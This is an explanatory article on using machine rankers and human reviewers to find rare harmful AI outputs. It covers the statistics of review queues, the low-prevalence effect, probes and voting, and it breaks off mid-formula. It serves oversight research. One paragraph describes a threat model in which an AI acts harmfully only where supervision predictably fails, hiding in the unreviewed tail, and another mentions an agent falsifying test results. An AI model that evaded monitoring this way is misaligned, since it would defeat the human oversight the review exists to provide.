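# Machine-ranked human review of AI outputs for rare harmful cases

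## Rare harms, limited reviewers and how success is measured

Machine-ranked human review is a way to search a large collection for the few items that matter. A program scores every item by how suspicious it looks, and people read the highest-scoring items first. Hospitals use it to sort scans, law firms to sort documents, and social media companies to sort posts. AI developers now use it on the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because millions of ordinary answers and actions may include a few harmful ones.

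Here, a *target* is an item the reviewer is looking for, such as a harmful AI output, a cancer on a scan or a post that breaks the rules. *Prevalence* is the share of all items that are targets. The method matters most where prevalence is very low, one in many thousands or less. Whether it works there depends on the reviewers as well as the program, since a reviewer can miss a target that is on the screen.

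### Why a random sample comes back empty

Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. People cannot read all of those outputs, because at one output a minute, judging a billion would take more than two million people an eight-hour shift. Yet a harm that occurs once in a million queries would occur about a thousand times in that billion. Parulekar and Liu (2026) likewise write in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into eventual certainties.

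A small random sample of outputs will often miss rare harms. In an invented example, which the arithmetic below also uses, a system produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, so prevalence is one in 10,000. The reviewers have time to read 2,000 outputs, which is their *review budget*. A random sample of 2,000 will contain 0.2 harmful outputs on average, and about 82% of such samples will contain none. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewers would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen outputs.

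Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the general rule that when an event is much rarer than 1/*n*, a sample of *n* almost always contains none. Finding none provides very little information about the true rate, which could be one in ten billion or far smaller. In the example, a clean sample of 2,000 is nearly as likely to come from the actual system, with its 100 harmful outputs, as from a system with none.

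### Four uses of a score

An item's *salience score* is the number a machine gives it to indicate how likely it is to be a target or how serious it looks. The *ranker* is the machine that produces the scores. It may be a classifier trained on past cases, a second language model instructed to look for problems, or a simple rule such as a list of keywords. The *queue* is the set of items reviewers receive, in order. People use salience scores in at least four ways, and evidence for one use is often weak evidence for another.

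One use of machine ranking is to reorder a queue that people will read in full anyway. Reviewers see the worst cases sooner, but since they would read every item in any order, they find more targets only if they read the items better.

A second use is to shorten the queue. Reviewers read down the ranking until the budget runs out, and nobody reads the rest, called the *tail*. A developer with large volumes of AI output has to use the ranking this way. Of the four uses, this is the only one in which the ranker alone can determine that no person will ever see a given target.

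Scores can also apply to parts of an item. Software may mark a part with a *cue*, such as a box around a patch of an image or a highlighted sentence in a long record. Cues affect where the reviewer looks within an item, which can help or hurt the review, but they don't affect which items are chosen.

Finally, a score can set each item's chance of being selected for review, so that suspicious items get a higher chance but every item keeps some chance. Wu and Hilton use a related method, *importance sampling*, on small language models. They draw inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare output is much more common, then re-weight the results to estimate its true rate. A review team can likewise oversample high-scoring items and still estimate how much harm there is across all outputs, provided it weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection.

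A single product may do several of these jobs. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes detection software for endoscopy as a second reader or triage aid that can also highlight suspicious regions. If doctors find more cancers with such software, that result alone is not enough to tell whether the sorting or the highlighting helped.

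### How many targets the process finds

For a queue cut at a budget, the number of targets found has a simple form. Let *N* be the number of items, *T* the number of targets among them and *B* the review budget. The ranker brings some share of the targets into the queue, and that share is the *queue recall*. The reviewers then recognise some share of the targets in front of them, and that share is the *hit rate* (medical studies call it sensitivity). So *T* × queue recall is the number of targets that reach a person, and

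targets found = *T* × queue recall × hit rate.

*End-to-end recall*, the proportion of all targets that the whole process finds, is the product of the two shares, so it can't exceed the smaller one. If the ranker is perfect but reviewers recognize only half the targets they see, the process finds half of all targets.

Suppose the ranker in the example has a queue recall of 60%. It places 60 of the 100 harmful outputs among the 2,000 that people read, so prevalence is 3% in the queue, compared with 0.01% overall, a 300-fold enrichment. With a hit rate of 70%, reviewers find 42 of those 60 and miss 18. The other 40 harmful outputs stay in the tail.

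Random review with the same budget puts *T* × *B*/*N* targets in the queue on average, here 0.2, and the reviewers recognise some share of those. Call that share the unaided hit rate. Ranking finds more when

*T* × queue recall × hit rate in the ranked queue > *T* × (*B*/*N*) × unaided hit rate,

and dividing both sides by *T* and by the hit rate in the ranked queue gives the break-even condition:

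queue recall > (*B*/*N*) × (unaided hit rate ÷ hit rate in the ranked queue).

The budget in the example covers 0.2% of the outputs. If reviewers read equally well in both conditions, a ranker with a queue recall above 0.2% beats random review. If the ranked queue reduced the share of targets they recognised from 90% to 30%, the ranker would need a queue recall above 0.6%, which is still very low. Reviewers with a 70% hit rate would have to read 600,000 random outputs to find the same number of targets, 42.

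Beating random review is therefore very easy when reviewers can read only a small fraction of the items, and a developer who does so has shown little about whether the process is good enough. It gets harder as the review budget grows. If reviewers can read half the items and hit rates are equal, the ranker needs a queue recall above 50%. If they can read all of them, queue recall is 100% by definition and only hit rates can differ, so a study of reordering in a fully read queue has to measure the readers' hit rates.

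A high hit rate in a ranked queue does not necessarily mean that ranking helped reviewers judge items better, because high-scoring items may be blatant cases that anyone would recognise. Suspicious items may also take longer to judge. If so, reviewers would get through fewer items from the top of a ranking than from a random sample in the same number of hours, and queue recall should be measured at that shorter queue length.

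A small laboratory case has the same structure. *Automating the Expert Eye* (2026) describes a classifier for force spectroscopy, in which experts search recorded force curves by eye for a rare pattern. Of the 970 curves in the test set, 13 were targets. The classifier flagged 89 curves, including 12 of the targets, so the experts had about one-eleventh as many curves to read, and prevalence rose from 1.3% in the test set to 13.5% in the queue. Queue recall was 92% on a budget of 9%, far above break-even for any plausible readers. With only 13 targets, though, the recall estimate is imprecise, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to nearly 100%.

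### What moves the hit rate

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to describe decisions under noise, gives a simple model of why a reviewer catches or misses a harmful item. In this model, each item gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, represented as a point on a line. The points for harmless items form a bell curve around a low value. Those for harmful items form a second bell curve around a higher value, and the two curves overlap. The reviewer chooses a point on the line as the *criterion*, the amount of evidence needed to call an item harmful, and flags everything above it.

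The part of the harmful curve beyond the criterion is the hit rate. The part of the harmless curve beyond it is the *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless items that the reviewer wrongly flags. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the *discriminability*, written d′ ("d-prime"). For curves of equal width,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve.

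A reviewer who catches 70% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2.2. In the ranked queue of 2,000, this reviewer flags 42 harmful outputs and 97 of the 1,940 harmless ones. If the same reviewer becomes more cautious and flags only 1% of harmless outputs, the hit rate drops to 44%. The reviewer's ability to tell harmful from harmless is unchanged, but the criterion has moved right. False alarms fall from 97 to 19, and harmful outputs found fall from 42 to 26.

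The hit rate can fall because reviewers become less able to tell harmful cases from harmless ones (a lower d′) or because they become less willing to flag a case (a stricter criterion). Better training or clearer material may raise d′, while instructions, feedback or a change in what the queue contains may correct the criterion. The distinction matters for rare harms because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*, and ranking the queue changes how common harmful cases are among those the reviewer sees.

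The same signal-detection model applies to the ranker, with the cutoff set by the review budget as the criterion. To put 60 of 100 targets in the top 2,000 of a million outputs, a ranker can include only 1,940 of the 999,900 harmless outputs, a false-alarm rate of 0.19%. If the scores for targets and harmless outputs follow bell curves of equal width, this requires a d′ of about 3.1, which is demanding. A ranker with a d′ of 2 would put about 19 targets in the top 2,000.

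| Budget of 2,000 from 1,000,000 outputs, 100 harmful | Random review | Ranker with d′ of 2 | Ranker with d′ of 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs in the queue | 0.2 | 19 | 60 |
| Prevalence in the queue | 0.01% | about 1% | 3% |
| Found at a 70% hit rate | 0.14 | 13 | 42 |
| Left in the tail | 99.8 | 81 | 40 |

Even the weaker ranker finds about 90 times as many harmful outputs as random review, but it still leaves four in five harmful outputs unreviewed.

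### Precision, and the trouble with balanced tests

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are targets. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the formula that ties it to prevalence. With *p* for prevalence,

precision = (*p* × hit rate) ÷ (*p* × hit rate + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate).

When *p* is tiny, there are so many harmless items that even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are targets. Plain accuracy doesn't show this problem. According to the same paper, a program can be 99% accurate at a prevalence of 1% without detecting a single target. In the running example, a program that labelled every output harmless would be 99.99% accurate.

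Test sets often contain a far higher share of targets than real life does, because testers need targets in order to measure anything. This raises precision but leaves the hit rate and the false-alarm rate unchanged, at least if the items are otherwise typical. The better ranker in the example has a precision of 3% at its cut. With the same cut, its precision would be 99.7% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs.

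Jaspers and colleagues measured the effect in RARE25, a competition in which 11 teams built software to spot early cancerous changes in images of the oesophagus. The hidden test set had about 26,400 images, of which 3,232 (12%) showed such changes. At the setting that caught 90% of the changes, the best system had a precision of 0.320. When the organisers resampled the images to one with changes for every hundred without, closer to what doctors see in routine surveillance, its median precision fell to 0.035, and no team reached 0.04. The winning system ranked images well by ordinary standards. Given one image with changes and one without, it scored the one with changes higher 92% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.

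Those figures imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 27%. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the same software at the same setting would raise about 3,000 flags for every real target. A claim that a detector "catches 90%" therefore means little without the number of flags it raises.

How much low precision matters depends on the use. Jaspers and colleagues worry that doctors who face alarms during a live procedure would lose trust in them and take longer over the examination. Low precision matters less when a ranker only fills a queue of fixed length, because the reviewers would read 2,000 outputs anyway, and a queue with 3% targets is much better than one with 0.01%.

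Recall can also be misleading. Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, examined AI tools for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects, including one that retrieves reports about pregnancy and one that removes patients' names. They list two sources of false optimism in such work, the unrealistic class balance described above and a lack of difficult positives, meaning that the targets in the test set are the easy ones.

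For a ranked queue, the shortage of difficult positives is the more serious problem. Anyone who knows the true prevalence can use the formula to correct precision, but no formula can correct queue recall measured on unrepresentative harmful outputs. If the harmful outputs in the test set came from a keyword search, a ranker that relies on similar words will score well on them but may miss every harmful output that uses different words. Noren and colleagues recommend examining individual cases in a structured way alongside the statistics. This seems right, because someone who reads the misses one by one can notice that they share a form, which isn't visible in a single percentage.

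### What remains in the tail

The reviewers in the example found 42 harmful outputs, but they can't tell from the queue that another 40 remain below the cut. To learn what they missed, they have to read some of the outputs ranked below it.

Suppose reviewers draw *n* random items from the tail and find no harm. If the true rate of harm there is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance is only 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

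A clean sample of 500 therefore bounds the rate at 3/500, or 0.6%. Across the 998,000 outputs in the tail, that bound allows for nearly 6,000 harmful outputs. The team's true end-to-end recall is 42%, but the sample is also consistent with a recall below 1%. Lowering the bound to about 40 harmful outputs would require a clean sample of about 75,000 items, more than 37 times the original budget.

The position is worse than that figure suggests, because the team can realistically expect a clean sample only if the tail holds well under 40 harmful outputs. If it holds 40, a random sample of 75,000 will contain three of them on average, and will contain none only about one time in twenty. If the team finds exactly three, its best estimate for the tail is 40, with a 95% interval from about 8 to about 117.

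The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful output they read. If they recognise only a fraction *h*, the bound becomes 3/(*h* × *n*). At a hit rate of 70%, the tail could still contain about 8,600 harmful outputs after reviewers found none in a sample of 500, and lowering that bound to 40 would take a sample of about 107,000. The real hit rate may well be below 70%, because people miss targets most often when targets are rare, as they are in a tail sample. Litigation teams have stopping rules for deciding when a tail is clean enough to leave unread, but those rules are subject to the same statistical limits.

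Some researchers try to estimate very low rates without examining as many outputs as random sampling would need. Wu and Hilton took language models of one, two and four layers, which are very small by current standards, and chose target words that the models produce between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They measured the true rates on more than four billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 model runs. Importance sampling did best, and all the main methods beat plain random sampling. Parulekar and Liu, working on the same problem in July 2026, found that methods which search for triggering inputs often find none for the rarest words and so estimate a rate of zero, as a random sample with no cases would.

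Their own method breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare steps. For example, a one-in-100-million event could become eight successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. This method was usually more accurate when over- and underestimates were penalized equally. A rival method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized more, and a safety team might reasonably prefer it for that reason. Both papers study single words from small models on artificial inputs, which is far from judging whether a long record of an AI system's work contains sabotage.

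Jones and colleagues tested full-size models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each query they measured the *elicitation probability*, which is how often the model produces the harmful behaviour when asked the same thing repeatedly. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so they could use 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. Of their forecasts about misuse, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the earlier ones. They also give a rate rather than a list of outputs, so a team that learns its tail probably contains dozens of harmful cases still has to find them.

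The analysis so far assumes that targets end up in the tail through the ranker's mistakes, but an AI system might also put them there deliberately. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), raises the possibility that a system intending to subvert human supervision would act harmfully only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. If such a system could predict what its ranker scores highly, its harmful outputs would collect in the tail, and extra reading just below the cut would help little. A random sample from the whole tail can still reach them, with the amount of reading required set by the 3/*n* bound.

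## Unaided search for rare targets in the laboratory

A random sample from the tail can uncover hidden harm only if the reviewer recognises it. Psychologists have studied this kind of recognition for two decades, mostly with pictures. Their experiments measure the hit rate people reach when no machine has sorted the items, which is the baseline for machine ranking.

### How rarity raises the miss rate

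In most laboratory searches before 2005, at least half of the displays contained a target. Targets are much rarer in real screening. Among 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America, three or four are likely to have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016).

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested whether this difference matters. Their volunteers looked for a tool in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

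A miss rate of 30% matches the 70% hit rate assumed in the earlier example, but harm in that example was a hundred times rarer than the tools were. Evidence at such low rates is scarce, because a volunteer would have to examine thousands of displays to see a single target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes one exception, a game in which players look for illegal items. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, which could explain some of the gap.

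Even trained searchers, such as radiologists and airport security officers, miss more targets when targets are rare, according to the review of earlier work in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). But people differ a lot. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) describe a study of 40 people in which eight found every rare target and three found none. In their own experiment with 141 students, scores in a search with 50% prevalence correlated at 0.67 with scores in the same search at 10%. A team could therefore learn something about its reviewers from a short test with many targets, which takes far less time than waiting for rare ones.

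### Judging more strictly and stopping sooner

Someone searching a cluttered picture inspects one object after another, deciding whether each is the target and when to give up. Rarity could affect either decision. The searcher may adopt a stricter criterion for calling an object a target, and so dismiss a target they have looked straight at. They may also lower their *quitting threshold*, the amount of searching they do before answering "no target", and so stop before they look at it.

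Stopping early and using a stricter criterion are hard to tell apart from hit rates and false-alarm rates, because each lowers both rates. Someone who stops early misses more targets, but also inspects fewer harmless objects and so has fewer chances to mistake one for a target.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, measured errors and response times while varying how often targets appeared. The criterion and the time people took to answer "no target" changed with prevalence, but discriminability (d′) and the time people took when they found a target did not. If rarity merely made people hurry, they should also have found targets faster, and a change in an overall criterion alone would not obviously explain why only the "no target" answers changed speed. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects both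 the criterion for judging each inspected object and the threshold for quitting the search.

Their model is weaker when targets are common, because it assumes that people who stop without finding a target always answer "no target". Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, point out that false alarms are very frequent when most displays contain a target, which suggests that people sometimes guess "target" without having found one. This matters less for rare harms, where anyone who guesses will nearly always guess that nothing is wrong.

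Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, proposed a simpler cause. People press the "no target" key so often that they sometimes press it out of habit after seeing the target. When Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, the misses largely disappeared. Other researchers, including Peltier and Becker, allowed corrections and still found the effect, which has been harder to eliminate in more difficult searches such as simulated luggage X-rays. Mistaken key presses probably explain some misses in easy tasks. A review tool should still have an undo button because it is easy to add, but it won't help a reviewer who never noticed the harm.

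### Seven remedies, one of which worked

In 2007 Wolfe's group tested seven ways of reducing the misses, including pairing searchers, forcing people to answer more slowly, adding common targets alongside the rare ones and putting several targets in one display. Peltier and Becker report that only one of the seven raised detection of rare targets. For that one, the researchers inserted short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback after each answer into a session that otherwise had rare targets and no feedback. False alarms also rose, which suggests that the bursts loosened people's criterion for reporting a target without making them better at telling targets from other objects.

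Later attempts had similar results. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, split each display in two so that people had less to search at once, but this did not help. In other studies that Becker and colleagues review, an eye tracker showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, but they did not search more thoroughly or miss fewer rare targets. Adding a second reader helped in one study but not in another.

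Researchers eliminated the low-prevalence effect by asking people to pick the object that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. The object people picked was often the target. But this procedure selects an object in every display, and the great majority of displays have no target, so another team also asked whether the chosen object really was a target. The effect then returned. People could find the best candidate and still be too reluctant to call it a target.

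### What people learn from feedback

The largest synthesis of these experiments, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026), supports the criterion-based account. This meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons between low prevalence (1–30%) and medium prevalence (40–60%) from 29 publications. It measured effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Criteria were stricter at low prevalence by 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Discriminability was lower by 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), so there was no reliable change in how well people tell targets from other items. The criterion shift grew by about 0.05 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence.

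The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, a pattern that can arise when journals publish mainly striking results. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a likelier explanation. They found about 140 comparisons that met their criteria but could get usable data for fewer than half. The effect certainly exists, but it seems safest to treat 1.80 as a high estimate of its size.

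Studies in which people received feedback after every trial found a larger shift, by 0.97 standard deviations, although the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. This can be reconciled with the 2007 result, where feedback was part of the only remedy that worked, if people use feedback to learn how common targets are. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and people become more reluctant to report anything. During a burst with 50% prevalence, feedback confirms a target half the time, and people continue to expect frequent targets in the trials that follow.

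Without feedback, the criterion can move the other way. In some tasks where people sort items into categories with no clear boundary, they begin to include borderline cases as clear ones become rare, an effect called *prevalence-induced concept change*. In search tasks, withholding feedback has usually weakened the low-prevalence effect without reversing it. Caruso and colleagues infer that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right. People who review AI outputs for harm often get little feedback too.

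Researchers have also changed expectations by giving false feedback. One team told volunteers that they had missed a target on 20% of the trials where they had correctly answered "no target", and both hits and false alarms rose. In a simulated mammogram task, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota exaggerated the number of misses in the summary after each block, and volunteers became too willing to report cancer. An employer would struggle to keep up this deception for long. Rewarding people more for finding rare targets is more honest, and Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) found in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* that it also helps. But when reward favoured one target and prevalence another, prevalence had the stronger effect.

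### Mixing known targets into the stream

A *probe trial* is an item with a known target, which the organisers slip in among the ordinary ones. Airports do this with software that projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and afterwards tells the screener it was a test. In a paper published in January 2026, Becker and colleagues asked whether such probes also help people find real targets.

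In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among slightly offset Ls. Each student did a control block of 250 trials with 10% prevalence and no feedback, and another block with the same 250 trials plus 50 extra ones with feedback. For about half the students, the extra trials came in a single burst with 50% prevalence. For the others, they were probes scattered through the block, all containing a target. The probes raised overall prevalence to 25% (75 of 300 trials), while prevalence among the real trials stayed at 10%. Students found more of the real targets in the blocks with extra trials, and the burst and the probes worked about equally well.

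A further experiment with 81 students tested whether the benefit comes from feedback or from this higher apparent prevalence. Students searched for either a T or an O. One letter appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. About half the students received feedback on the probes, while the others could not tell probes from ordinary trials. The hit rate for the frequently probed letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and the gain did not differ reliably between the groups. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by raising perceived prevalence.

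They still recommend feedback, partly because without it a missed probe can't change a person's sense of how common targets are. When they analysed the groups separately, the less frequently probed letter benefited only among students who received feedback. That group also had a higher overall hit rate (75.1% against 68.0%), but this is weak evidence for feedback because the figures include the control block, in which nobody received any.

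The benefit did not extend to targets that the probes left out. In an experiment with 160 students, those whose probes always contained the same letter became better at finding that letter but not the other one. The probes raised the overall share of trials with a target, but lowered the share with the unprobed letter from 10% to 7.5%.

Eye tracking showed that the probes reduced misses by changing where people looked first. Thirty-two students searched displays of 24 letters, again with one letter in 80% of the probes. Students who often saw an O in the probes began with round letters, and those who often saw a T began with straight ones. In the control block, students missed 32% of targets, more than half of them without ever looking at the target. With probes, the share of all targets missed this way fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. With or without probes, students inspected about the same number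 of letters before giving up (16.8 compared with 16.5) and were about equally likely to look at a target and fail to recognise it.

Probes for AI review would therefore have to resemble the harms that reviewers might meet. Planting obvious requests for weapons instructions may make reviewers better at finding such requests but no better at catching an agent that quietly falsifies a test result. Becker and colleagues raise the same problem for luggage screening, where threats take many forms. They think probes from a broad category such as weapons might improve detection across the whole category, but no one has shown this yet.

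False alarms stayed at about 2% or less in the letter experiments, too few for the researchers to calculate d′ or the criterion. Where harmless and harmful items look more alike, probes might raise false alarms, as the bursts did in 2007. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), planting known cases (catch trials) did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

### When voting makes misses worse

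Organisations often give each item to several people and take the majority answer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can backfire. It reanalyses experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous "blasts" or as harmless. The students knew the prevalence of blasts in each block and received no feedback during the main part of the experiment. At a prevalence of 10%, individuals missed 51.1% of blasts on average. Knowing that blasts were rare was evidently enough to make students miss many of them, even without feedback.

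Suppose each person recognises a blast with probability *p*, and three people vote. The majority is right if all three recognise it, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The hit rate of the vote is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

With a miss rate of 51.1%, *p* is 0.489, and the formula gives 0.1169 + 0.3666 = 0.4835. Three voters miss 51.6% of blasts, slightly more than one person does. Seven would miss about 52.4%, and 101 about 59%. The formula gives a result below *p* whenever *p* is under 0.5, so majority voting makes a group even more likely to give whichever answer its members already favour. At the 27% hit rate for the rarest items in the airport game, three voters would find only 18% of them.

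Epping and colleagues saw the same pattern when they drew groups of one, three, five and seven answers from the data. Larger groups missed more blasts at 10% prevalence but fewer at 25% and 50%.

The calculation assumes that all blasts are equally hard to find and that people err independently, but neither assumption is quite true. *Errors in visual search* (2024) reports that misses of clearly visible targets are almost entirely random, while people repeatedly miss a larger share of the hard-to-see targets. A second reader can catch a random miss but will often repeat a systematic one.

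Requiring only one flag out of three avoids the problem with majorities. Three independent readers who each find 48.9% of targets would together find 87%. If each reader wrongly flags 5% of harmless items, the group would flag 14% of them. For rare and serious harms, the extra flags can be worth accepting if someone has time to check them.

### Changing the feedback and recalibrating the answers

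Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants saw two streams of images mixed together. Two-thirds of the images came from the stream the researchers wanted labelled, in which 20% of cells were blasts and participants received no feedback. The remaining third had known answers, and participants received feedback after each one. The researchers set the prevalence of blasts in this feedback stream at either 20% or 50%. Some participants answered yes or no, and others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

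When blasts made up 50% of the feedback stream, participants missed fewer blasts in the other stream and raised more false alarms, whichever way they answered. The true prevalence in that other stream was 20% throughout, so the change came from the feedback images.

The researchers also tried to correct the answers afterwards. If people's probabilities are systematically too low, images with known answers will reveal it, and a formula can raise them. Epping and colleagues used

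ln(*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)) = α × ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) + β,

where *p* is the stated probability and *f* the corrected one. A positive β raises every probability, and an α above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a stated 35% becomes 59%, and the image moves from "probably harmless" to "probably a blast". The researchers estimated α and β from the feedback images, first for each participant and then for the averaged answers of nine participants.

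| Answers, with 20% blasts in the feedback stream | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | about 35–40% | about 10–15% |
| One person, probability corrected for that person | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | below about 3% |
| Nine people, average of individually corrected probabilities | about 55% | below about 3% |
| The same average, corrected again for the group | about 9% | about 3% |

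Correcting each person's answers separately made misses much more common. When only one cell in five is a blast, an accurate probability for a doubtful cell is often below 50%, and the researchers counted everything below 50% as "harmless". Each participant had also seen only a modest number of feedback images, so the individual estimates were unstable.

The averages of nine people's estimates were far too low. In one example, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. Raising the averages moved many of those images above 50%, so misses fell to about 9%.

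This last correction doesn't change how the images rank by suspicion, because the formula always turns a higher average into a higher value. The gain over the uncorrected averages therefore came from moving the cutoff. A review team that collects probabilities could get the same result without the formula by lowering its threshold for a second look, if it had enough known cases to choose the threshold well. The main difficulty would be collecting those cases at a prevalence of one in 10,000.

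Probabilities are useful even without correction. At the 20% feedback setting, averaging nine probabilities produced far fewer misses than combining nine yes/no votes. A person who thinks an image is 45% likely to be a blast counts as a "no" in a vote but still raises the average.

All the group results depend on nine readings of each image. A team that can do 2,000 readings could review only 222 AI outputs with nine people per output, leaving the rest of the queue unread. Repeated reading makes more sense for a small set of doubtful cases than for a whole queue.

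A ranker trained on reviewers' past decisions is also likely to miss many of the kinds of cases they missed. When Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the yes/no group labels, which missed 28% of blasts, the classifiers missed 24% of blasts in new images.

### From pictures to text

The 62 comparisons in Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis used medical images, luggage, objects, shapes and single letters, but no prose. Epping and colleagues warn that the effect may be stronger or weaker in content moderation. Claims about people who read AI outputs are therefore extrapolations, though some are safer than others.

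The stricter criterion seems the most likely effect to carry over to the review of AI outputs. It appears with many kinds of image, among experts and novices, and in the blood-cell task, which involved little searching. The students looked at a cell and judged it, much as a reviewer reads and judges a short chatbot answer. Text also stays in view until the reader moves on, as a screening image does. That makes review more like these experiments than like older studies of vigilance. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that people in those older studies watched for brief signals.

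But whether an AI output is harmful is often a matter of degree, unlike whether a letter is a T. Reviewers who receive no feedback might respond to rarity by widening their idea of harm, as people do in some categorisation tasks. They would then flag more borderline outputs instead of missing serious ones more often. A clear written definition with examples might limit this widening, but these experiments do not test that.

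Early quitting is harder to apply to transcript review. A reader can skim a long transcript, the full record of an AI system's session, or stop halfway, but it is unknown whether rarity encourages this in the way it shortens a search through 12 letters. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (2022) suggests that people rely less on how common targets have been when they watch a continuous stream and make no separate decision for each item. Someone scrolling through an agent's log may therefore behave differently from someone who must mark each output as harmful or harmless.

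The finding that probes guide the eyes towards certain shapes has no direct equivalent in reading. Reviewers might learn from probes to look for particular words, which would help them find harmful transcripts containing those words but could draw their attention away from other harmful transcripts. The advice to vary the probes seems sound for text, but the 8-point gain in the letter task is weak evidence of how much a reviewer of transcripts would improve.

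Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis fell between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. Harm in unranked AI outputs may be far rarer. A ranked queue, such as the earlier one with 3% targets, is closer to the conditions researchers have studied, but psychologists still consider 3% low prevalence. Reviewers of such a queue would probably still miss many of the harmful outputs they were shown, especially if they believed that harm was as rare in the queue as in all the outputs.

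## Marking suspicious places inside an image

Reviewers sometimes miss a target because they never look at it, so software can mark suspicious places for them. Radiologists have used such software on mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, for more than twenty years. *Computer-aided detection* (CAD) analyses the image and draws a cue, such as a red box or an asterisk, on anything that resembles a cancer. The radiologist then decides whether the marked spot is one.

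Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites large studies that found computer-aided detection (CAD) did little to improve cancer detection in clinics, despite an estimated cost of over $400 million a year. One problem is that developers typically test CAD on image sets with unrealistically many cancers. Laboratory experiments with rarer targets show that marks can help people find some cancers but make them miss others.

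### Marked and unmarked cancers

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, pasted images of a cancer onto healthy mammograms, so they knew the right answer in every case. In their first test of CAD, 24 people without medical training each examined 5,000 mammograms, of which 100 (2%) contained a cancer. The researchers placed the CAD marks themselves, as red boxes. Of the 100 mammograms with a cancer, 60 had a box around the cancer, 20 had a box around healthy tissue, and 20 had no box. Boxes also appeared on 1,170 of the 4,900 healthy mammograms.

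People found cancers fastest, and missed the fewest, when the software's box was in the right place. They missed more when it was in the wrong place and most when there was no box, about 25%. That was significantly more than another group of 24 people missed at the same prevalence without computer-aided detection (CAD). The software therefore seems to have made people worse at finding the cancers it left unmarked. But the group with CAD had five times as many mammograms to examine, so boredom may explain part of the difference.

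Kunar and colleagues call this over-reliance. Some reliance is reasonable, though, because the absence of a mark is evidence that an image is healthy. By Bayes' rule,

odds of cancer in an unmarked image = overall odds × (share of cancers without a mark ÷ share of healthy images without a mark).

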